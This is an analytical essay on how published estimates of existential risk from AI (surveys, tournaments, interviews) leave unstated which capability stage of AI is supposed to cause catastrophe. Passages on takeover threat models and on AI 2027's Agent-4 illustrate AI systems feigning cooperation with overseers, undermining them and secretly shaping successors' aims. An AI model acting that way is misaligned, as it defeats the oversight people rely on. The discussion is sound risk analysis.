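# The capability stage assumed in published estimates of existential risk from AI

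## What a risk figure specifies and what it leaves open

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, forecasters and writers have estimated its probability in surveys, tournaments, reports, books and interviews. Two people can both say "5% by 2100" while imagining different AI systems. One may be thinking of software about as able as a skilled office worker, running in millions of copies, and the other of a system far more capable than any human, which might arrive decades later.

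In conversation, people call such a figure p(doom), a term with no fixed definition. They quote these figures side by side, average them and argue about the differences, usually without asking which AI is supposed to cause the harm. A reader who wants to know has to check the wording of the original question.

### The five parts of an estimate

A complete estimate states an outcome, a cause, a time limit, a condition and a failing system. Few published figures state all five.

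*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that the word "doom" can cover. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment may leave people numerous and well off, but they have no real influence over the direction of civilization and no way to regain it. All three count as existential catastrophes. AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims hold lasting control of the world, can accompany any of the three and need not kill anyone.

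A person's risk figure can double depending on which outcomes it covers. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate the human population, and he quotes this figure as his p(doom). If those AIs do not want this, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently damaged in some other way, such as through a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. Counting both outcomes raises the figure to 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30).

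The cause matters because it affects what kind of AI a figure covers. Risk "from AI" can come from a system that pursues its own aims, a person who misuses an obedient system, or a slow transfer of decisions to machines. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a system with little autonomy can still help a harmful user, so a figure that includes misuse covers weaker systems than a figure for takeover alone.

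Only some estimates specify a date. The organisation Globaia collects p(doom) figures in *How It Could Go* and converts the dated ones to a yearly risk using 1 − P = (1 − p)^75, where P is the chance of disaster by 2100 and p is the chance in any one year. A 5% risk by 2100 becomes about 1 in 1,500 a year. The 10% figure from the newest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers cannot be converted this way because the survey sets no date. The formula also assumes the same yearly risk throughout the 75 years, which suits a dam, one of Globaia's comparisons, better than it suits AI. If the danger from AI comes with a particular kind of machine, the risk is close to zero until that machine exists.

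The time frame given for a risk is weak evidence of how capable the assumed system is. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. "Very near term" suggests systems not much more capable than today's, but someone who expects very fast progress could use the same words about a superintelligence.

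A probability is conditional if it assumes that something else, called the condition, is true, and unconditional if it does not. Some conditions concern what people do. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AIs will want humanity gone if companies keep to their present level of safety effort, and 50% if they pursue safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives push them. Forecasters can easily leave a condition unclear. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability, says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. Its documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they did not. The group now forecasts on the condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

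The remaining part is the failing system, the AI whose behaviour causes the catastrophe. People most often leave this part out, and even careful lists of what makes these figures hard to compare tend to omit it. Globaia finds people answering at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. It adds that the figures differ in time horizon and conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining estimates that rest on different conditions, horizons or outcomes. Neither list has a separate entry for how capable the AI is.

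### A rough scale of stages

A capability stage describes how capable AI is at a given point. The usual rough scale starts at human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as people across most work. It continues to AI that automates AI research and ends at superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. A related term, transformative AI, does not fit neatly on this scale because it is defined by the size of AI's effect on the economy or society rather than directly by its capability.

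Each author defines the stages differently. Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has finer steps. Its Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, and its Superhuman AI Researcher can run all of the project's software research without people. A later stage matches top experts at nearly everything. The model's superintelligence comes after that, and exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional. In this model, AI takes over AI research before it equals the best people in other fields, so "human-level" and "automates AI research" do not always come in the same order.

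There is a case for dropping the phrase "human-level". *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, predicts that weak AIs will have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If so, the bottom of the scale has no clear boundary, and two people who both say "human-level AI" may disagree about whether it already exists.

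The time between stages is disputed. *AI 2027*, a scenario written to show how fast progress could be, has a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligence arriving within months of each other. Simulations in the AI Futures Project's model range from a gap of months between fully automated research and superintelligence to a fizzle, in which further progress has to wait for more computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The 2026 update somewhat slowed the model's projected progress by accounting for the time needed to train new systems with each improvement.

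Alexander expects a longer wait, with a median of ten years from AGI to an AI that could make a century of technological progress in one year. He puts a quarter of the probability below two years and a quarter above fifty. Others doubt that AI will make this advance. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, who disagreed about whether AI that builds better AI would lead to runaway growth in ability. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of AI's recent proofs of famous problems are correct but sees no sign of a process that could keep improving itself without human direction.

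All these estimates of the gaps are judgements. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The disagreement still matters, because a risk figure that doesn't state its stage is less precise when the gaps are longer. Someone who expects the stages to pass within months loses little precision by saying only "AI". For someone who expects ten years between them, the human-level period is long enough to have its own chances of disaster and of repair.

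### The AI assumed and the AI that fails

Many questions do mention a level of AI, but only as a supposition. For example, a question might ask respondents to suppose that human-level AI exists and then ask how things will go in the long run. This leaves open whether human-level AI itself would cause any harm, because the answer has to cover everything that such AI goes on to build and everything that people build with its help. A respondent who considers human-level AI harmless and superintelligence lethal should give a high figure. Similarly, someone asked in 1890 how many people the motor car would kill in the long run would have had to count deaths from vehicles several times faster than any then on the road.

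Adding a short deadline only partly narrows the question. If the wording is "within ten years of AGI", the stronger system has a 50% chance of arriving in that window by Alexander's numbers, so the answer still combines the risk from AGI with the risk from the stronger system.

The effect is the opposite when a question assumes a later system. A question that begins "suppose superintelligence exists" leaves out most of the catastrophes that weaker AI might cause, because a world that had suffered one might never build superintelligence.

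### Adding up two stages

The relation between these figures takes one line of arithmetic. Call the probability of catastrophe at a given stage, supposing that the world reaches that stage without an earlier catastrophe, the stage hazard. Write h1 for the hazard of human-level AI (stage 1) and h2 for the hazard of superintelligence (stage 2). Then:

total risk = P(stage 1) × h1 + P(stage 1 reached, no catastrophe there, stage 2 reached) × h2

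A person might think that human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't cause one, they think superintelligence has a 50% chance of following by 2100 and, if it follows, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. For simplicity, this example assumes that any catastrophe also happens before 2100. The risk from human-level AI (stage 1) is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. The probability of reaching superintelligence (stage 2) without an earlier catastrophe is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.38, so the risk from stage 2 is 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.076. The total risk is 11.6%.

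The same beliefs give a different answer to each of several reasonable questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| If human-level AI arrives, will it cause a catastrophe? | 5% |
| Will human-level AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 4% |
| Will any AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 11.6% |
| If human-level AI arrives, will any AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 14.5% |
| If superintelligence arrives with no earlier catastrophe, will it cause one? | 20% |

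This person could publish any of the five figures as a p(doom) without changing their mind about anything. Pooling several people's probabilities into one causes problems when they have answered the questions in different rows.

The formula holds even if the stages are not independent, because it follows from the ordinary multiplication rule for probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about a similar calculation. The outcome and deadline must be the same throughout, and h2 must be estimated for a world that has already come through stage 1, including anything it learned and any damage it suffered. The formula also needs a convention for cases that span both stages. If a human-level system secretly gives its successor bad aims and the successor then takes over, the catastrophe happens at stage 2 and belongs in h2, even though its cause arose earlier. Few forecasters publish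 anything this explicit, though Christiano has given separate figures for takeover by the systems people build and by the smarter systems those systems go on to build.

### Why people place the risk at different stages

The best-known argument that early systems could be enough is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which assumes machines with roughly human abilities rather than superintelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates Karnofsky uses, whoever trained the first one could then use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy or rent more hardware, and run more copies. People would also have spread them through companies, and perhaps armies, because doing so was advantageous.

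It is less clear how much of h1 this supports. Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, so his argument is about whether they could win, not whether they would try. The head count also depends on running costs, and will be far lower if the first human-level systems are expensive to run. Alexander thinks that humans probably lose the ability to stop AI only when it is at least superhuman and widely used, or when it is a full superintelligence with a smaller role in the economy. On that view, the early systems are mostly too weak to be unstoppable.

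Later systems are stronger, which would tend to make h2 the larger hazard, but the work that people and machines do in between might reduce it. Alexander asks what the least intelligent AI would be that could solve the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). He suggests that it might be no cleverer than the top human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies for what would amount to centuries of thought. If that AI comes before the ones that humans cannot stop, it could make those later systems safe. A gap of several years would also give people time to study human-level systems, catch some of them misbehaving and change course.

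All of this depends on the early systems being trustworthy. A badly aligned one might only pretend to do safety research. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 appears to cooperate with its overseers while undermining them, and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. Alexander doubts this would be easy, because an AI that wants its successor to share its aims has to do the alignment research properly and hide the real results, which gives people more chances to catch it than if it merely slacked off.

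The two hazards are linked. If early systems are hostile but too weak to act, h1 would look reassuringly low and h2 would be high. If early systems are sound and have enough time to work, they could bring h2 below what the power of a superintelligence alone would suggest. No data settle which case is more likely, so well-informed people can place most of the risk at opposite ends of the capability scale.

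### Three labels

Each published estimate gets one of three labels, depending on whether its wording specifies the system that fails, only an assumed system, or neither.

In Alexander's 20% estimate, the systems that fail are the first AIs that humans could no longer stop. This description is based on their power over people, so it leaves their exact place on the capability scale open. Other estimates specify only a system that is assumed to exist, not the one that fails. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI that outperforms humans at all tasks comes into existence. Another question in that survey specified neither an assumed system nor a failing one. It asked for the probability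 that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Most remarks to journalists also specify neither. The summary at the top of The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at no less than 10%, but it gives neither a date nor a type of AI.

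The label describes a question without judging its quality. A question that names neither system is a good way to get the total in the formula, provided that respondents remember to add both stages. If a question supposes that human-level AI arrives, the answer should be that total divided by the chance of its arrival, leaving aside any catastrophe that weaker AI could cause. Only an estimate that specifies which system fails can isolate a single term.

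## Surveys of AI researchers and of AI safety specialists

Newspaper reports that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI often draw on the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of those with working addresses, 15% (2,778 people) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results as a preprint, and a journal version followed in October 2025.

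AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results have been slow to appear. In a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. At the end of October, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed them as "coming soon". Other publications have continued to use the 2023 answers, including the April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

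Opinion may well have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, and neither was about the probability of disaster, so the 5% can't be updated from these answers.

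### Four questions about disaster

Almost everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, AI Impacts asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist" and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts uses the term HLMI for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also received one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

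| Key words | System specified | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI exists; its impact "in the long run" is extremely bad | Assumed system only | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | Neither | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | Neither | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | Failing system, stage left open | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

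Only the control question describes the AI that fails, which must be "advanced" and beyond human control. AI Impacts did not define "advanced", so a respondent could picture anything from a slightly better chatbot to a superintelligence. The questions about "future AI advances" are broader. They cover misuse and AI-assisted war as well as loss of control, at every stage of AI capability.

The HLMI question does define its system, and the definition is more demanding than the phrase "human-level AI" suggests. Such machines do better than people at AI research, among other tasks, so anyone who accepts the supposition is imagining AI that could automate its own development. The definition concerns what is feasible and leaves open whether companies have put the machines to work. On the rough scale of capability stages, HLMI is beyond human-level AI, at the automation of AI research, one stage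 below superintelligence.

Even the researchers who wrote up the survey did not always distinguish these stages. The preprint's abstract says that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from "superhuman AI" more likely than bad ones, although the question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, corrects the term to "high-level machine intelligence". Both abstracts also combine the four disaster questions into one range, reporting that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, thought it at least 10% likely that "advanced AI" would cause something as bad as extinction. The 38% comes from the question that assumes HLMI, and the 51% comes from the control question, which has no stated assumption.

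The survey also asked about eleven worrying scenarios over the next thirty years. 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Neither scenario requires HLMI, and these concerns probably influenced at least some of the answers about "future AI advances".

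Respondents also estimated the chance that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%. This question is the closest the survey comes to covering whether AI will behave dangerously, but it specifies a year rather than a capability stage. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so many of them were presumably describing systems weaker than HLMI when they answered about 2043. A low estimate for 2043 is therefore compatible with a high one for later systems.

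At least one of these dates now looks too late. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but AI has since produced proofs of famous problems that Klainerman accepts as correct. If the strong systems are arriving sooner than respondents expected, answers to a question with a deadline should now be higher. The HLMI question has no deadline, so its answers should change only if people now think differently about the danger itself.

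### What "in the long run" covers

An answer about the long run has to account for AI development after HLMI, and the same survey shows how much of it respondents expected. AI Impacts asked 282 of them to suppose that HLMI exists and say how soon there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer was a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty.

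According to these answers, if HLMI is built, something close to superintelligence will more likely than not exist thirty years later. I say "close to" because the question explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that matched the best human surgeon for a thousandth of the price would count. The 60% is therefore too high, by an unknown amount, as an estimate of superintelligence in the usual sense.

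A short calculation shows how little the median of 5% reveals about each stage. Suppose that one person holds both median views and that thirty years is the whole of the long run. Let h1 be the hazard of HLMI itself, and h2 the hazard of the vastly better machines that have a 60% chance of following. Then:

0.05 = h1 + (1 − h1) × 0.60 × h2

If HLMI is harmless (h1 = 0), h2 is about 8.3%. If h1 is 3%, h2 is about 3.4%, and if h1 is 5%, h2 is 0. Respondents holding any of these three views would give the same answer on the questionnaire, although they disagree about how the risk is divided between HLMI and later machines and would probably want different precautions. A group's medians need not describe any actual member, so these figures illustrate the ambiguity and do not reconstruct what the respondents believed.

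How quickly one stage would follow the other depends partly on whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up. AI Impacts put the argument for an "intelligence explosion" to 299 respondents. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

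| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Another 298 people estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. Their median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. Grace and colleagues found these opinions remarkably stable across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The only median that changed was the one for vastly better machines within thirty years, which rose from 50% to 60%.

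The median respondent put a 90% chance on it taking more than two years to get from HLMI, meaning machines that can do every job, to something far stronger, and a 40% chance on it taking more than thirty. The survey has no figure for the danger of that period alone.

The long gap also helps to explain why adding "within the next 100 years" made so little difference. The mean dropped from 16.2% to 14.4%, which is small enough to be chance, and the median did not change. With an even chance of HLMI by 2047, most respondents would expect both HLMI and many years of its successors before the deadline, which is 2123 if counted from 2023. The hundred-year limit therefore includes nearly all the capability stages, whereas a ten-year limit might have separated them to some extent.

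### When the answers do not add up

The mean answer is 9% for the question that assumes HLMI and 16.2% for the question about "future AI advances", which does not. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because assuming HLMI removes the possibility that such machines never arrive. The outcome in the HLMI question, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", is also at least as broad as the outcome in the other, extinction or similar disempowerment.

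The two are hard to reconcile by putting the extra risk in worlds where HLMI never exists, perhaps because weaker AI destroys civilization first. If HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, worlds with HLMI contribute 0.80 × 9% = 7.2 points of the 16.2. The other 9 points would have to come from the 20% of worlds without it, where the chance of catastrophe would need to be 45%, which few people can have meant.

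The gap between the means is more likely due to the answer format than to the supposition of HLMI. In the HLMI question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, which tends to leave some probability for each. In the extinction questions, they wrote a single number in a blank, so a worried respondent could put 80%. A minority of very high answers raises the mean but has little effect on the median, and both medians are 5%.

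Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. If researchers had become much less worried about AI, both should have fallen. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original venues held very similar opinions to the rest.

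The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% when the question covered AI advances in general, but 10% when it covered only loss of control of advanced AI. This is odd because the general question includes loss of control, so a respondent should give it at least as high a probability.

No respondent saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. The median also exaggerates the difference between the answers. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, with few answers in between, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the group answers 10% or more. The share who did so was 51.4% for the control question and 41.2% for the extinction question where it was lowest. A difference of at most about ten percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

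Chance does not account for all of it, though. The means also differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the control question also had the higher mean, at 20.5% compared with 15.7% for the general question. The wording of the control question seems to raise the answers. Respondents may find a specific route to disaster easier to picture than "advances", or some may have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated only what would follow from it. In that case, their answers would be conditional probabilities, even though the question was not explicitly conditional.

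The extinction questions can still be used together. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that if some respondents put at least 5% on catastrophe ever happening, others at least 5% on catastrophe within a century, and others at least 5% on a more specific version, then the group as a whole puts at least 5% on catastrophe ever happening. This works because the broad event includes the narrower ones, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. The 5% is therefore a fairly solid lower bound on the total risk that researchers assign across all stages.

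The *FAQ* also counts the HLMI question as further support, but this reasoning is weaker. If HLMI has an 80% chance of existing, a 5% chance of catastrophe given HLMI becomes a 4% chance overall, before adding any risk from weaker AI. The discrepancy is small here because the question allows HLMI to arrive at any time, and many respondents presumably thought it would arrive eventually. The discrepancy would be much larger with a deadline of 2040.

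The researchers are not necessarily good forecasters. Their estimates of when AI will reach a milestone depend so heavily on how the question is asked that they date the full automation of labour almost seventy years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Even when a question defines a stage well, respondents may picture it differently.

### Surveys that name a system

Some other surveys tie their figures more closely to a particular kind of AI. The oldest and clearest is *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), for which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants assessed several dangers separately, including "superintelligent AI". Their median estimate was a 5% chance that it would cause human extinction before 2100.

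That number matches the AI Impacts median, but the questions differ. Sandberg and Bostrom's question covers only extinction caused by superintelligence before 2100, so it leaves out disasters caused by human-level AI. It also doesn't assume that superintelligence will exist, so the 5% already includes the chance that nobody builds it in time. A participant who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 would have to put the risk of it causing extinction at about 10% to answer 5%. The AI Impacts question about "future AI advances" has no deadline, includes permanent disempowerment and covers every kind of AI. Someone answering both questions with the same beliefs should give a higher figure for this one, but the two groups, surveyed fifteen years apart, both gave 5%.

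*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is an online copy of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts later used the term for a more capable machine, one that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two results conditional on HLMI may therefore refer to quite different systems.

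Müller and Bostrom drew their 170 respondents from four groups, including participants at conferences on AGI and the hundred most cited authors in AI. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among the most cited authors. Respondents also estimated the probability that, once HLMI existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

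Their impact question has almost the same form as the later AI Impacts one. Both cover impact "in the long run" and have respondents assign probabilities adding up to 100% to five outcomes. The mean probability given to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", was 18% across all respondents but only 8% among the most cited authors, the group most like those AI Impacts surveyed. Ten years later, AI Impacts got a mean of 9% for a much more demanding definition of HLMI.

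The resemblance is weak evidence, since only about thirty of the most cited authors replied. However, it is what one would expect if the answers depend mainly on the words "in the long run". Assuming a more capable system excludes any danger from weaker machines but still counts all the danger that comes later. If respondents think most of the danger comes late, the capability level assumed at the start will hardly affect their estimates. It would have a far greater effect on answers about the first five years after HLMI.

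Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and set the bar for AGI higher still, defining it as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. Alexander's AGI, which can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, could fall well short of that. An AI that outdoes the best scientists can surely do AI research, so Field's respondents were considering a system at or beyond the point where AI takes over its own development. For them, the period "after AGI" starts closer to superintelligence than it does for Alexander.

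Field focused more on why experts disagree than on the size of the risk, and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. This difference affects any survey that doesn't specify what kind of system fails. Respondents who see AI as a tool will mostly count misuse and accidents, which can happen at an early stage, while those who see it as an agent will count failures that begin once it can get away with disobeying, which may be much later. The two groups could report the same probability for "AI" while having mostly different events in mind.

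### Surveys of specialists

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 responded. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

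Neither question supposes a particular AI or sets a date. The one about unintended behaviour covers any AI that misbehaves, whatever its ability. The outcome is also broad, since a comfortable civilization that never leaves the solar system might count as drastically worse than it could have been, even if nobody in it had lost control of anything. This broader outcome could explain part of the gap between Bensinger's 30% and the 10% in the AI Impacts control question, although both questions are about AI departing from its makers' intentions.

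Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closer to asking which kind of AI would cause a catastrophe. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Their answers give each scenario's share of the total risk but do not estimate the total.

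Only one of the five scenarios specifies a capability stage. In that scenario, "superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. In a second, many AI systems seek influence while appearing to cooperate, until people can no longer correct them. These systems have to be capable, but together they might succeed at a level where one alone would fail, so the scenario fits anything from roughly human-level AI upwards. In a third, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, such as profits or reported crime, and gradually loses the ability to steer towards what people actually value. This process could begin with ordinary software.

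The remaining two scenarios are a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. Both could happen at an early or late stage of AI capability. A military that trusts a mediocre warning system could start a nuclear war, and a dictator could use an obedient superintelligence to hold power permanently.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found that respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and that most were very unsure of their own estimates. Because of this disagreement, readers can't tell from a specialist's total risk figure which capability stage the specialist has in mind, so surveys have to ask. If specialists agreed that nearly all the risk came from a sudden superintelligence, readers could take "20%" from any of them as a figure for that stage.

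These shares can be used to split part of a total risk estimate by capability stage. A researcher who puts the total risk at 20% and attributes a quarter of it to the superintelligence scenario gives that scenario a 5% chance. The other 15 percentage points cannot be assigned to a stage, because the remaining scenarios could involve AI at more than one stage. A survey that classified catastrophes by the capability of the AI involved, rather than by how events unfold, would allow the whole estimate to be split by stage.

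In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, its organisers surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. This survey again asked for the total risk. The 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers made public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

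The organisers defined AGI with some care for a separate question about timing, and the median respondent expected a 50% chance of it by 2033. The risk question mentioned neither AGI nor AI, so the 25% strictly includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war and any other cause. Given who they were, most attendees probably had AI chiefly in mind, but quoting the figure as the risk from AI adds a restriction that was not in the question. The date does not narrow down the capability stage either, because the period extends 67 years past the median date for AGI, long enough to include human-level systems, their successors and anything those successors build.

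The survey's critics were more concerned with who answered it and what they had been reading. Memos had circulated among the attendees, some of them highlighted by the organisers, and might have influenced the answers. An organiser granted that the effect was real but thought it smaller than the critics did, because many attendees would have considered these questions long before and many had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. That reply is a reasonable answer to the concern about the memos, but it does less to address the concern about who attended, since a summit on existential security will mostly attract people who already think the danger is serious.

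How respondents are selected can have a large effect on survey estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to a version of the AI Impacts question on "future AI advances" from the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. Self-selection was one likely reason for the higher mean. The question also included an added parenthesis about AI development going on "unimpeded", people answered in bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

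AI researchers are also a selected group, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of them may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The opposite concern, that worried researchers were more likely to reply, has less support. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, compared with 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

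Grace and colleagues leave open whether thinking about the subject makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. The 9% is still well below the specialists' 20% to 30%. Differences between the questions explain some of the remaining gap, but the specialists probably also hold different beliefs about the same systems or have more powerful ones in mind. No survey has asked both groups the same question about the same capability stage.

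## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy and give them months to argue with each other, whereas survey respondents may spend a minute on each answer and never learn how good it was. Tournaments also collect forecasters' reasons in writing, and these sometimes show what kind of AI a forecaster had in mind when the question didn't specify.

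### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The other 89 were experts on various risks, about 30 of whom answered as specialists in AI.

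The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team wrote up its main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written arguments.

Tournament organizers cannot wait until 2100 to score forecasts for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-run events are poor stand-ins for long-run ones. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and closer predictions earned higher scores.

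This method gives people a reason to think about how others will answer, but it does not require them to agree on what the question means. A participant could correctly predict that most superforecasters would answer below 1% without knowing whether those superforecasters had chatbots or a superintelligence in mind.

The main extinction question asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by a given date. A separate question covered catastrophes in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median answers were:

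| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both questions specify AI as the cause and set a deadline, without giving a capability stage for either an assumed system or the system that fails.

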